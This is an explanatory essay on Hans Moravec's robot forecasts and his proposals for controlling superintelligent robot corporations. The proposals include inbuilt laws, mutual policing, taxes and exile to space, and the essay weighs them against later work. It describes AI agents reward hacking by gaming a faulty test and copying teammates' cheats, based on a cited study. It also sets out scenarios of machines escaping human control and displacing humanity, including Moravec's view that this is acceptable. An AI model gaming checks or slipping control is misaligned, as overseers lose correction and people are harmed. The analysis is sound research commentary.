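# Hans Moravec on the danger and control of intelligent robots

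## Who Hans Moravec is and what he expected of robots

Hans Moravec is a roboticist who spent most of his career at Carnegie Mellon University. From the 1970s on, he also wrote about the future of robots. He expected machines to match human intelligence within decades, to take over all necessary work soon afterwards, and eventually to replace humans as the dominant form of life.

He was cheerful about this. Moravec (1978) wrote in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that however benevolent people make the machines, "homo sapiens will simply be outclassed", and that the ratio of people to machines would approach zero. He added that this "may not be as bad as it sounds". His tone was the same ten years later in his book *Mind Children*. One passage from the book, quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, opens by assuring readers that what awaits is "not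 oblivion" and describes a human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Christopher introduced an interview with him in *Hans Moravec* by reporting his view that robot rule is inevitable and won't be so bad.

These opinions are an odd combination. His values explain part of it, but a good deal comes from how he expected robots to develop, a view he formed through his own work.

### Work and main texts

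As a doctoral student at Stanford in the 1970s, Moravec worked on the Stanford Cart, a mobile robot that carried a television camera and was steered remotely by a large computer. It could get through a cluttered obstacle course in about five hours, according to his curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*. This slowness shaped his later writing. In 1978 he described a vision program that needed several minutes to process each camera image, so he often waited hours to learn whether a change had helped. He could not try some improvements that he was almost certain would work, because a run would have taken days or weeks. He concluded that the computers in AI laboratories were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at the tasks nervous systems do best, and that his colleagues preferred not to talk about it.

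Moravec forecast that machines would succeed humans, but his daily work was on robot navigation. From 1980 to 2005 he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon. Its best-known method, the occupancy grid, divides a robot's surroundings into cells and gathers statistical evidence on whether each cell is empty or full. In 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, which makes industrial vehicles that navigate by camera.

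Moravec makes most of his argument in four texts. The 1978 essay appeared in the science fiction magazine *Analog* in February 1979. The book *Mind Children* followed in 1988, and the article *The Age of Robots* in 1993. His second book, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*, came out in November 1998, though it is often dated 1999. The 1993 article matters most for the question of control, because in it he goes step by step from the first household robots to what machines might do in space after 2100.

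### Four generations of universal robots

Moravec uses "universal robot" to mean a mass-produced, general-purpose robot that runs programs for physical tasks as a personal computer runs programs for data. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) expected four generations of these robots, about one per decade. He measured their computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second, and matched each generation to a class of animal. Six years later, in his *Scientific American* article *Rise of the Robots*, he kept the sequence but raised the computing power.

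| Generation | Dates (1993) | Ability it adds | MIPS (1993) | MIPS (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2000–2010 | Perception, handling and movement, under fixed programs | 1,000 (reptile) | 5,000 (lizard) |
| Second | 2010–2020 | Learning on the job | 30,000 (mammal) | 100,000 (mouse) |
| Third | 2020–2030 | Modelling the world | 1,000,000 (primate) | 5,000,000 (monkey) |
| Fourth | 2030–2040 | Reasoning | 3,000,000 (human) | 100,000,000 (human) |

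The figures are rough. In the 1993 article itself, Moravec estimated that a whole human brain needs ten trillion operations per second, or roughly ten million MIPS, which is more than he estimated for his human-class robot.

In *The Universal Robot*, a forerunner of the 1993 article, Moravec (1991) illustrated these abilities by imagining a robot that bangs its elbow while chopping meat for beef Stroganoff. A first-generation robot would keep banging its elbow, so its owner would have to find it another place to work or beg the software company for a fix.

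A second-generation robot has alternatives at each step, such as chopping with the right hand or the left, and each alternative has a numerical weight. A "pain" program detects collisions and lowers the weights of the robot's most recent actions, so after enough collisions with one hand the robot switches to the other. A "pleasure" program raises the weights of recent actions when a task goes well or the batteries are full.

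Moravec's third generation of robots carries a simulation of its surroundings. The robot cooks a meal many times in simulation, bangs its simulated elbow, adjusts the weights, and gets it right the first time it cooks for real. If the simulation also covers people, the robot can watch someone do a job and copy it. By 1999 Moravec was imagining such a robot explaining that there are candles on the table because its owner likes candlelit dinners and it likes to please its owner.

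In the fourth generation, a reasoning program works on top of the simulation. A person can state a purpose and leave the robot to work out the steps, even if the purpose is as open-ended as "earn a living" or "make a smarter robot". From this generation on, the machines design their successors.

Much of what Moravec later proposed for controlling robots depends on details of this design. The pain and pleasure programs determine what a robot wants, and he would put inbuilt laws in them. They are far simpler than the intelligence that serves them. New abilities also start in the factory. Supercomputers under human supervision do the learning for the first generation, and the second generation learns on board. Factory simulations screen the second generation's conditioning programs before the third generation carries its own simulator. Reasoning likewise moves from the factory to the robot.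 On this schedule, the makers would have had about ten years with each ability before putting it into a machine that shares a house with people.

Moravec thought the robots could still do harm. He wrote that the conditioning programs would interact in ways "far too entangled to anticipate accurately", and that some candidate programs could damage the robot or endanger the people testing it. He therefore wanted to try them in simulation first.

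### How the dates moved

Moravec got his dates by estimating how much computing a brain does and then asking when a computer of that power would be cheap. His yardstick was the retina, whose circuits detect edges and motion much as robot vision programs do. In the 1999 version of the sum, the retina handles about a million small image regions ten times a second, and a program needs at least 100 instructions for each detection:

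1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the retina's processing tissue. From that ratio, Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 75 million MIPS, which he rounded up to 100 million. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) reasoned that humanlike machines make economic sense only once they cost less than humans, say when the computer costs about $1,000. He expected that to happen in the 2020s.

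He had been much more hopeful earlier, in the 1978 essay. He calculated there that human equivalence would take about a million small computers at $1,000 each, so a million dollars bought a thousandth of what was necessary. He expected prices to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, which would bring the total cost down to a million dollars. Machines that think as well as humans could therefore appear in about ten years if the software kept pace.

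*Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) reviews how his expectations had changed. In 1974 he thought that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could wire together enough chips in ten years. By the end of the decade he saw that nobody would pay for such an effort, and he estimated about 20 years with the kind of effort that went into the weapons laboratories. This recollection makes his early predictions look better than his 1978 essay does. In the mid-1980s he used the retina to re-estimate the computing power needed, and predicted a $10,000 computer that could supply it by about 2020 or 2030. For *Robot* he scaled up by volume of tissue instead of number of neurons, which raised the estimate tenfold, but the price of computing had fallen faster than he had expected. The hardware date stayed at about 2030, now for a $1,000 machine. In *Rise of the Robots* he gave 2040 as the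 date for a freely moving robot with human intellectual abilities.

In Robot Books' *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), the interviewer objected that Moravec's forecast was still forty years away, as it had been in 1988, and asked whether it would be like fusion power. Moravec answered that fusion now seemed only ten years away. The 2004 note contains a better reply. Computing did get cheaper, but for two decades this led to cheaper machines, while the computers available to robotics researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS. Those computers became faster only from about 1990, and robots then began to do things they couldn't do before, such as driving long distances at speed.

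That supports the price curve, but it gives less support to the assumption that ability follows from computing power, on which all the dates depend. Moravec did at least say that this assumption would fail if people found some animal or human skill that robots could not acquire even with enough computer power to match a whole brain. In 1999 he saw no evidence of such a skill.

### Why the order matters

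For the control of robots, the order in which machines gain abilities matters more than the exact year. Moravec is best known for the observation, now called Moravec's paradox, that reasoning, which people find hard, is easier for machines than seeing and moving, which people find effortless. In the early 1970s, programs could prove theorems about as well as college freshmen, while the best robots took hours to find and pick up a few blocks. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had hundreds of millions of years to become good at perception and movement, while abstract thought may be less than a hundred thousand years old.

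Moravec expected the reasoning programs of the 2030s to be "quite superhuman" but still ignorant of the world. In 1991 he said that a medical program of the day might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. He expected robots to gain the missing knowledge over decades of handling real objects. That knowledge would then be distilled into simulators that a reasoning program could consult. He therefore thought that human-like general intelligence would have to wait for robots to mature.

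Moravec expected robots to mature in shops, factories and homes. He had watched early industrial customers send back machines that, after a month of flawless work, wedged themselves in corners, rolled over employees' feet or fell down stairs. To be acceptable, a robot had to work for six months without trouble. After the industrial vehicles he foresaw small vacuum cleaners, then cleaning robots with arms, then the universal robot. People would thus live with robots less intelligent than themselves for some thirty years before they met one that could outthink them. Moravec did not present this in 1993 as an argument for safety, but it is important to his picture because it gives makers and lawmakers decades of practice on easy cases.

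AI has since developed in a different order. Newman wrote in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* (September 2026) that virtually all the visible progress is in knowledge work, which can be done inside a computer, and that robotics has no equivalent of ChatGPT. The 1993 timetable puts 2026 in the middle of the third generation, with adaptive robots already at work everywhere. But according to Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, most robots in use are still single-purpose industrial machines, and the more versatile ones "remain glitchy". They quote a robotics director at Google DeepMind who expects robots in daily life in 5 to 10 years. A humanoid has run 100 metres in 8.64 seconds, faster than any human, but Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University pointed out in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) that no robot can yet reliably do a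 household's laundry from basket to ironing.

Moravec was right about which abilities are hard for machines, but he was wrong to expect that reasoning and language would have to wait for them. Machines learned both without first mastering physical tasks such as cooking. Engineers now put general-purpose AI models into robot bodies, whereas he had expected reasoning programs to learn from robots' experience. The long period of experience with slow-witted household robots that he expected has mostly not happened. This does not refute his proposals for control, but it leaves much less time to get them right than he had allowed.

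### What "danger" can mean

In the later debate, *superintelligence* means a mind that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Moravec used the word in 1993, when he wrote of superintelligent companies that would steer their customers "like adults redirecting toddlers" and called freely growing superintelligence "too dangerous for Earth". *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its makers, or humanity, intend. Moravec did not use that word in *The Age of Robots*, but his inbuilt laws are an attempt at alignment. Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later warned that superintelligent AI could destroy what humans value, made alignment central to the problem.

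Somebody who asks whether robots are dangerous may be asking whether they will malfunction, whether humans will lose control of them, or whether it would be bad if they replaced us. These questions can have different answers. A machine may work flawlessly while doing something its owners want to stop but cannot. Humans may keep full control and still have nothing left to do. A person may also expect control to fail eventually without minding that it will.

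Moravec thought that robots would fail often at first and that testing and demanding customers would eliminate the faults. He believed that inbuilt laws, taxes and competition would keep robot companies obedient on Earth, apart from an occasional rogue, while machines far out in space would gradually escape human control. He did not think it would be bad if machines replaced humanity, because he regarded them as "mind children", humanity's offspring by culture if not by genes.

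## How law, taxes and competition were meant to control robots

Moravec expected that by about 2050 companies would run without human staff, with machines doing the management, research and legal work as well as the labour. People would still own these robot corporations, but "only nominally", according to The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), a notice of his second book. With no human employees to refuse an order or report a crime, control had to come from outside the company.

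In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec started from existing corporate law. A corporation can own property and make contracts, but it has no right to life, since competitors can drive it out of business and a court can dissolve it. Fines, operating restrictions and dissolution would work even on a company that has no humans to imprison. He also proposed a new control, writing the law into the company's own software. Moravec (1995), in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, repeated the scheme almost word for word and called it "essential to keep fully automated companies cooperating".

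### Laws inside the machine

The mind of a robot corporation would have the same structure as a fourth-generation robot's. A powerful planner would propose actions, simple pain and pleasure programs would score their simulated results, and the company would take the action that scored best. Those programs would encode the law. The planner could then be far cleverer than any human, because it would not set the company's goals.

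Moravec compared this with the three short laws that the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots, which tell them not to harm people, to obey people and to protect themselves. He wanted something much longer, perhaps the entire body of corporate law, with human rights and antitrust provisions and weights to settle conflicts between provisions. He thought companies built this way would have "no desire to cheat" and would be "happy to die to ensure their legality".

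An invented example, not Moravec's, shows how such a law differs from an ordinary one. A company can earn 100 lawfully or 130 by cheating, with a 20% chance of being fined 100 if it cheats. The fine costs 20 on average, so cheating is worth 110, and a company that cares only about money will cheat. Regulators could stop it by catching more than 30% of cheats, but that is hard against a company smarter than they are. If the company also has an inbuilt penalty of 50 for any plan that breaks the law, cheating is worth only 80 before any fine, so the company obeys even when it is certain that nobody would catch it.

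This is why Moravec believed that inbuilt laws, which do not depend on detection, would provide "enormous safety". They do depend on the size of the penalty. A penalty of 50 would reduce the value of a 200 fraud to 150, so the company would still choose it over the lawful option worth 100. The law module must also recognise the offence. If the planner finds a harmful act worth 125 that the module fails to recognise, no penalty applies, and the company again chooses it over the lawful option.

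Moravec saw this problem. He expected robot corporations to occasionally find "creative interpretations" of their laws, and he wanted a period of tuning to restore the laws' intended spirit. It seems doubtful that a period would be enough. In the same article, he wrote that a theorem prover, the kind of program he expected to write robots' plans, will find a correct solution "of whatever generality, subtlety and deviousness is required", if one exists. A search that strong, checked by a much simpler program, will tend to find loopholes wherever they benefit the company. Tuning also requires the company to accept correction, which is doubtful if, as the instrumental convergence thesis claims, agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as survival.

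The basic idea has nevertheless aged well. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in high-stakes settings should have "a strong motivation to obey the law" as one of their "basic drives", which is very close to an inbuilt law. Such an agent would be loyal to the people it works for but refuse to do anything illegal for them. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), an evaluation of the proposal, traces it to the law of agency, which assumes that human agents have their own duty to obey the law and remain accountable for breaking it. The proposal has drawn some academic interest. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) records a meeting of more than forty scholars.

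O'Keefe and colleagues worry most about governments. A state staffed by "AI henchmen", which would carry out unlawful orders more willingly than human officials, would be much more prone to tyranny. Legal immunity often protects officials from being sued afterwards, so a motive that keeps AI from breaking the law in the first place is most valuable there. Moravec wanted to control companies both ways, by punishing those that got out of line and by putting laws in their software to stop them beforehand.

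The law-following proposal differs from Moravec's in how it gets the law into the machine. Earlier legal scholars mostly imagined translating a few rules into formal code, because they assumed that computers could not interpret a statute. Current AI systems can reason about legal texts "with some reliability" and search for new cases as the law changes. This removes a weakness in Moravec's design, in which a simple module had to contain all of corporate law. A system that understands the purpose of a statute should recognise many more offences than one that relies on a list of axioms. But people then have to trust a complicated learned system, rather than a simple module, to apply the law honestly.

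Robots that obeyed every law could still do harm, because lawmakers wrote the laws for people. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts that are harmless when a human does them become harmful at superhuman speed or scale. For instance, large numbers of AI agents could learn to get around rules written to stop human traders from manipulating financial markets. Many laws also depend on intent, which is hard to establish in a machine. In the example above, the harmful act worth 125 might be legal.

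### Companies that police one another

Moravec did not expect inbuilt laws to work every time. An accident, an unforeseen interaction between programs or human malice could produce a rogue company with superhuman intelligence and "unpleasant goals". He therefore proposed police clauses, inbuilt laws that would make law-abiding robot corporations act together against a rogue by refusing to do business with it and, if necessary, using force. Machines as capable as the rogue, rather than humans, would have to outwit it. Antitrust clauses would limit collusion and make any overgrown company split into competitors, so that no single company could outmatch all the others.

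In a 1995 interview for *Wired*, the writer Charles Platt asked Moravec whether robots would look for loopholes, as businesses do, and steal from each other or cheat on their taxes. Moravec pointed to the police and antitrust provisions. Platt objected that these were a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, and that the system still seemed unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people created it, and called crafting the machines and their laws "the most important thing humanity ever does".

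For the period in which humans still depend on robot corporations, Moravec's confidence was conditional on people doing a very difficult job well. That is a bigger concession than his cheerful tone suggests. He expected the best minds of the 21st century to take on the job but gave no reason to think they would succeed.

Platt's objection can be taken further than he took it. The police clauses are part of the same body of inbuilt law as the rules they enforce. If a flaw in that law makes one company go rogue, other companies with the same law may have the same flaw, so the companies meant to police it could fail too. Mutual policing therefore protects people much less against failures that companies share, or that spread between them, than against independent failures.

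*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether AI agents pick up bad behaviour from one another, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code aimed at particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly fail the test or report it, or it could cheat, typically by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

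Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams, agents could open a record showing their teammates' work and whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat there, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and planted one persistent cheater in each. Every agent saw the work of six neighbours, but not whether it had been accepted or rejected. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

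Rejecting cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always marked as rejected, cheated anyway. Warnings from honest agents helped more if they came early. When one of six teammates had cheated and the record carried no marks, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the check had accepted a cheat, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

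This is a fairly distant test of Moravec's police clauses. Vaid put the rule in the agents' instructions rather than in their motives, where Moravec would have put it. Unlike Moravec's police, the agents could not punish a cheater or cut it off. Most experiments used a single model, while Moravec wanted a variety of competing companies. All the tasks were programming problems, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat.

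One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. This fits Moravec's view that the right motives make the difference, although Vaid mentions other research where an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. But the results count against the assumption behind the police clauses that lawful companies will stay lawful while they watch a rogue succeed. They also suggest that the police would have to act before the rogue's methods paid off.

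### Taxes, votes and customers

Companies that never break the law could still leave people with nothing to live on. Moravec expected robots to take over farming and manufacturing while humans worked to entertain one another. This would not last, because a service economy depends on people in the primary industries spending their wages on services, and the robots replacing them would not buy any. Money would accumulate with the owners. In what he called the "ridiculous extreme", robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford.

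Moravec thought a majority with free time would not tolerate a small class of hereditary owners and would vote to change the system. James Albus, who headed the automation division of the US National Bureau of Standards, had suggested giving every citizen stock in trusts that owned automated industries. Moravec preferred to extend Social Security, the American state pension. Taxes on robot companies would subsidise it, and the retirement age would fall gradually to birth. He told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that he saw no answer except redistribution "despite my free-market reflexes". Incentives to work hard would be pointless once even the best human could not compete with a machine. He also suggested international rules to make robot companies pay the local population in countries too weak to tax them.

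Robots would pay for all this, but only humans would vote. Moravec called the vote "one of the very few advantages humans retain". Voters' main task would be to protect their pensions. They could not ask for too much, because companies would leave communities that taxed them too heavily.

The taxes would also keep companies interested in people. Ordinary goods would be too cheap to bring in much profit, so a company would have to keep inventing things that humans wanted to pay for its taxes. Customers would therefore decide which companies survived, and their tastes would steer the evolution of robots.

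Moravec also admitted that companies competing for customers would build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and manipulate people with "subtle cues and nudges". He offered no remedy, and he seems not to have noticed that this threatens much of his scheme, because the customers are also the voters who set the taxes and approve the inbuilt laws. A company that can shape what people buy can probably shape how they vote, and its large tax bill would give it a motive. An inbuilt law could forbid manipulation, but somebody would have to define how it differs from ordinary advertising.

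The economist Robin Hanson is more optimistic about humanity's retirement. In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson (2009) compares it to choosing a country to retire to. A sensible retiree checks whether prices are low and whether people will respect his property, rather than whether they share his values. Hanson argues that, likewise, we should care most that robots vastly more capable than humans keep the peace with us under the same law they use among themselves.

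Hanson's argument supports Moravec's emphasis on law, but for a different reason. Moravec's robots obey because their makers gave them a taste for obedience, whereas Hanson's robots can want almost anything and still respect property because they too need a working legal system. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, Hanson answers readers who feared extermination. He says short people could kill all the tall people tonight, but such revolts are rare because blond people might be next and because short people have close friends who are tall.

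The comparison is weaker for people who have nothing to offer. *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, a reply to Hanson, begins by arguing that a creature with the power to take a human's property would do so if the property, minus the cost of stealing it, were worth more than anything the human might produce with it. Retired humans produce very little by robot standards, so their safety would depend on the cost of stealing. That cost could be high if theft from humans made robots fear for their own property, or low if robots treated humans as a separate case, which they might easily do. Hanson himself notes that violence is more common between groups that live apart.

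A more serious objection applies even if robots always obey the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states and markets serve people largely because they depend on them. About 60% of US output goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which has given them reasons to educate their populations and extend political rights. If machines do the work, those reasons weaken. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would lose little by ignoring its citizens, and automated security forces would not refuse to put down a protest.

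Moravec's pension could make this worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that redistribution makes people depend on the state for their income just as the state stops depending on them. They point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to citizens. Moravec had used such countries as an encouraging example, admiring Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for spreading their oil wealth broadly within a generation. Both descriptions may be accurate, since people can live comfortably with little say in government. But Moravec's pensioners were supposed to protect their income by voting, and voters could not remove the ruler in any of those three countries. His other model was Switzerland, where citizens do have that power, but most of them also work.

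*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises two such scenarios, including gradual disempowerment, and notes that accounts of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Moravec assumed the same, so he could not use that objection. Kulveit and colleagues show why states would have less reason to look after people, but they do not prove that states would stop.

Robots with human rights law built into their motives would refuse some orders that a government had strong incentives to give. This would restore part of the check that human soldiers and officials now provide. However, a government that no longer needed its citizens might rewrite the law and remove that protection.

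### Why he trusted robots more than enhanced humans

Moravec had few qualms about keeping superior minds in what he called "disenfranchised bondage". Enslaving a human takes force, indoctrination and constant vigilance because humans have inherited needs that conflict with servitude. He argued that a robot, by contrast, "can be constructed to enjoy the role". He thought evolution had already produced similar cases in the worker castes of social insects and in mothers who sacrifice themselves for their young. He told Blair that something like love would be natural in a robot that serves a person, since it would estimate what made its owner happy and adjust its behaviour to suit.

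Human instincts evolved in small tribes. When food and shelter run short, a strong tribe may drive out or exterminate a weaker one, and Moravec suspected that crowded cities set off the same reflexes. He expected prosperity to calm most of this aggression, though some individuals or groups would still want to do harm. He thought ordinary humans could do little damage in a world full of robot guards, provided that inbuilt laws limited the powers companies could sell to people.

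A person who replaced body and brain with machine parts would be much more dangerous, because they could have a robot's abilities without any inbuilt laws. Moravec thought that if governments banned such conversions, some people would convert in secret, which could lead to "very ugly confrontations" when others found out. If governments allowed conversion freely, transformed humans "might routinely trample the planet".

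Moravec proposed a compromise under which people on Earth could improve their health, appearance, strength, intelligence and lifespan within broad human limits. Anyone who wanted to go further would have to give up legal standing as a human, including the vote, the pension, police protection and the right to live on Earth. In return, they would receive enough money to set up a home in space, and complete freedom there. Voters might let someone leave a copy behind, with its psychology altered so that it preferred to stay.

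The rule follows from the rest of the scheme, in which Moravec trusted a mind only if people had designed its motives. It also means Earth would pay its least accountable residents to become as powerful as they liked elsewhere. Moravec knew that activity in the solar system could threaten Earth, and suggested that the police clauses might develop into a planetary defence.

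## Why he accepted that machines would replace humans

Moravec designed his controls for Earth, but he expected robot corporations to have good reasons to leave it. High taxes would discourage large, dangerous facilities on the ground, while competition for customers would require massive research projects. A company could do this research cheaply in space by sending a small "seed" colony to an asteroid, where it would grow on local material and sunlight and radio new product designs home.

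A space division would remain tied to Earth's laws and customers while its parent company survived. But companies fail, and the division would then keep running without an owner, taxes or a market. *Superhumanism*, Platt's 1995 *Wired* interview, quotes Moravec describing the result as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Moravec called these divisions Exes, a word he also used for former humans who had given up their legal standing and left Earth. Ex-humans would have no built-in laws. Ex-companies would start with such laws, but the laws would rarely apply and would matter less and less as the divisions redesigned themselves without human voters.

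Moravec told Platt that the Exes would soon outgrow the machines on Earth. They would turn the available matter into machinery, use all the sunlight, and eventually want the planet too. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he said. He expected the takeover to be "swift and painless", since people would not understand what was happening to them. He thought his whole projection was at least 50 percent likely.

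In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, his synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec wrote that the machines could "displace us from existence" rather quickly. He was "not as alarmed as many" by this possibility because he considered the machines "ourselves in more potent form". He thought people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". Moravec (2000) repeated the passage almost word for word in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. In both texts he thought people could induce "tame" superintelligences to support them "for a while", but the future belonged to the "wild" ones.

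Moravec's case has five premises. The first is a prediction that competition will favour machines. The other four are reasons not to mind being replaced: the machines are our descendants, they will stay decent, individuals can join them, and stagnation would kill us anyway. Someone could accept the prediction and reject all four reasons.

### Competition

Moravec predicted in his 1978 essay that machines would replace humans. He argued that machines as clever as humans would cost far less to produce and maintain, and could operate in open space, where humans need expensive pressurised colonies. A machine society would therefore double in size much faster than a human one. In mixed societies, humans would become "a parasitic drag", so the communities with the most machines per person would grow fastest and soon do most of the thinking in the solar system. He concluded that the ratio of people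 to machines "approaches zero".

That conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the ratio of humans to machines would approach zero even if ten billion people lived undisturbed on Earth while machines multiplied elsewhere. Humans disappear only if the machines also take what humans need to live. Moravec added this claim in the *Wired* interview, but whether it holds depends on what the machines want as well as on how fast they multiply.

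Competition also decides the outcome only where nobody limits it. Moravec proposed limiting it on Earth through taxes, antitrust law and a ban on turning oneself into a robot. Voters who could enforce those limits might also forbid self-copying colonies in space, or at least stop paying people to found them. His best answer would be that a single colony that escaped the ban could be enough to displace humans. A colony that started at one tonne and doubled its mass every year would match the mass of the whole asteroid belt in about 61 years. Humans could therefore avoid displacement in principle, but the ban would have to work almost perfectly and for ever.

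Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, holds a similar view today. He argued in his 2023 talk *AI Succession* that people should prepare for machines to succeed them, and he gave a four-step argument in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. First, nobody governs humanity as a whole, so nobody can impose a common policy. Second, researchers will work out how intelligence works. Third, they will not stop at the human level. Fourth, the most intelligent beings will gain the most power and resources over time. Sutton added that people can choose whether to see such machines as their offspring or as strangers. His four steps support the prediction that machines will succeed people, but they give no reason to choose the friendlier attitude.

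### Descent by culture

Moravec saw intelligent machines as humanity's descendants. In 1978 he wrote that "a direct descendant of our culture, but not our genes, inherits the universe". He saw humans as already half cultural. *No Loyalty to DNA*, Leithauser's 1989 *New Yorker* review of *Mind Children*, quotes his description of people as "uncomfortable halfbreeds, part biology, part culture" and takes its title from another of his remarks. If what matters in a person is the mind and what it has learned, a robot that carries these forward is as much a child as a baby is.

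Robin Hanson, the economist who preferred law to shared values, develops the argument in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), where he credits the phrase to Moravec and the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Hanson uses "gene" to mean anything in a person that codes for their behaviour and that of their descendants. He argues that most such human genes have been cultural for at least the last ten thousand years. He says AI makers are now giving machines a tendency to value love, laughter, law and liberty, which those machines will pass on to the machines they build. Hanson concludes that AIs are literally our descendants, and that fighting them because they are strange would be "a huge evolutionary mistake". He compares fighting them to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case the people in space one day outnumber those at home.

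Language models give Hanson's view some support, because they learn from enormous quantities of human writing, a more literal cultural inheritance than the hand-written programs Moravec had in mind. But a machine can learn everything its makers wrote without caring what happens to them. Hanson also wants people to leave their artificial descendants free to choose what they will become, and descendants with that freedom may abandon love and law. Natural selection favours instincts to help one's descendants, but that doesn't settle much, since people who use contraception act against natural selection and few of them think they have made a mistake.

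Moravec compared robots to children most forcefully when Platt spoke of humanity's "demise". He answered that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of their parents. The comparison holds in one respect, since people can be glad about a future they will not see, run by people who do not think as they do.

Moravec's comparison of robots to children fails where he most needs it. Parents die of age or illness, not because they have children who take over from them. In Moravec's future people need not die at all, since he expected robot physicians that could rebuild a live human from fragments or digital recordings. The people whom the Exes displaced would otherwise have gone on living, and so would their ordinary children. The Exes' success would therefore comfort them as little as a parent would be comforted by the success of a child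 who had killed the others.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, denied that robots would be our children. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000), a *Wired* essay that discusses Moravec's *Robot*, he argued that a robot's existence would probably be unlike a human's in any sense we understand, and that people who moved their minds into machines might lose their humanity. Joy worried most about self-replication, because robots, engineered organisms and microscopic machines, unlike bombs, might copy themselves out of control. He wanted people to give up developing the most dangerous of these technologies.

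### Decency among Exes

If the machines kept human decency, it would matter less whether they were really our children. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec gave two reasons to expect them to keep it.

One was reputation. A human can keep up relationships with about two hundred people, but an Ex, with a memory like a credit bureau's, could permanently remember billions. Beings that live forever and forget nothing would find it much easier to trade if others could trust them.

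The other was caution. Even a superintelligence cannot foresee everything, especially when it deals with beings more complex than itself. Moravec therefore expected an Ex to divide its mind into a detailed design, which it would change often, and a "constitution" of general principles, which it would hardly ever change because they had worked for a long time. Ex-humans would probably stay decent ("why choose to become a psychopath?"), and ex-companies would probably keep much of corporate law.

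Earlier in the same article, he had written that an entity that fails to keep up with its neighbours "is likely to be eaten", and that another would then use its matter, energy and useful thoughts for its own purposes. He thought this might be routine for humans who stayed too long on Earth before becoming Exes. A few might escape, like newly hatched turtles crossing a beach under hungry birds. Others could arrange good terms for their absorption in advance, which he compared to "Faust soliciting bids for his soul".

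On a mailing list in 2001, Samantha Atkins, a sympathetic reader of Moravec, doubted that he had ever described Exes lying in wait for newcomers from Earth, and thought it extremely unlikely that they would. Fehlinger (2001), in *Re: Disquieting transhumanism*, replied that he had bought *Robot* again to find the passages, which are in its fifth chapter.

The two descriptions can both be true if Exes are decent only to one another. Moravec told Platt that robots would seldom go to war because fighting wastes energy and "a third entity can eat the pieces". That protects a being strong enough to put up a serious fight. Reputation protects a being that others want to trade with, or whose treatment they take as a warning. Humans would be too weak for the first protection, and Exes would neither value their trade nor take their treatment as a warning. An Ex that absorbed a human need not lose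 the trust of other Exes, just as people who eat fish can still trust each other with money.

The constitutions do not close this gap, because Moravec expected them to evolve too. Variants that worked better would replace the others, so a rule of kindness to slow creatures would last only if it took few resources or brought some advantage. Moravec suggested to Platt that the machines would be interested in us as their past, as we are interested in the origins of life. That interest might not protect us, since biologists who study the origins of life generally make no special effort to spare bacteria.

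Moravec thus gave fairly good reasons to expect an orderly society of machines, but they are not reasons to expect that it would leave humans alone.

### Moving minds into machines

Moravec also took comfort in the idea that individual people could join the machines by moving their minds into computers, a procedure he described in his 1978 essay. A surgeon, probably a robot, opens the skull of a conscious patient and examines a clump of about 100 neurons. The surgeon writes a program that simulates the clump and wires it to the surrounding brain. The patient presses a button to switch between the neurons and the simulation, and should notice no difference. The surgeon then removes the neurons and goes on to the next clump, until the whole mind is running in the computer. The mind can then think a thousand times faster, travel by radio and keep spare copies in case of accidents.

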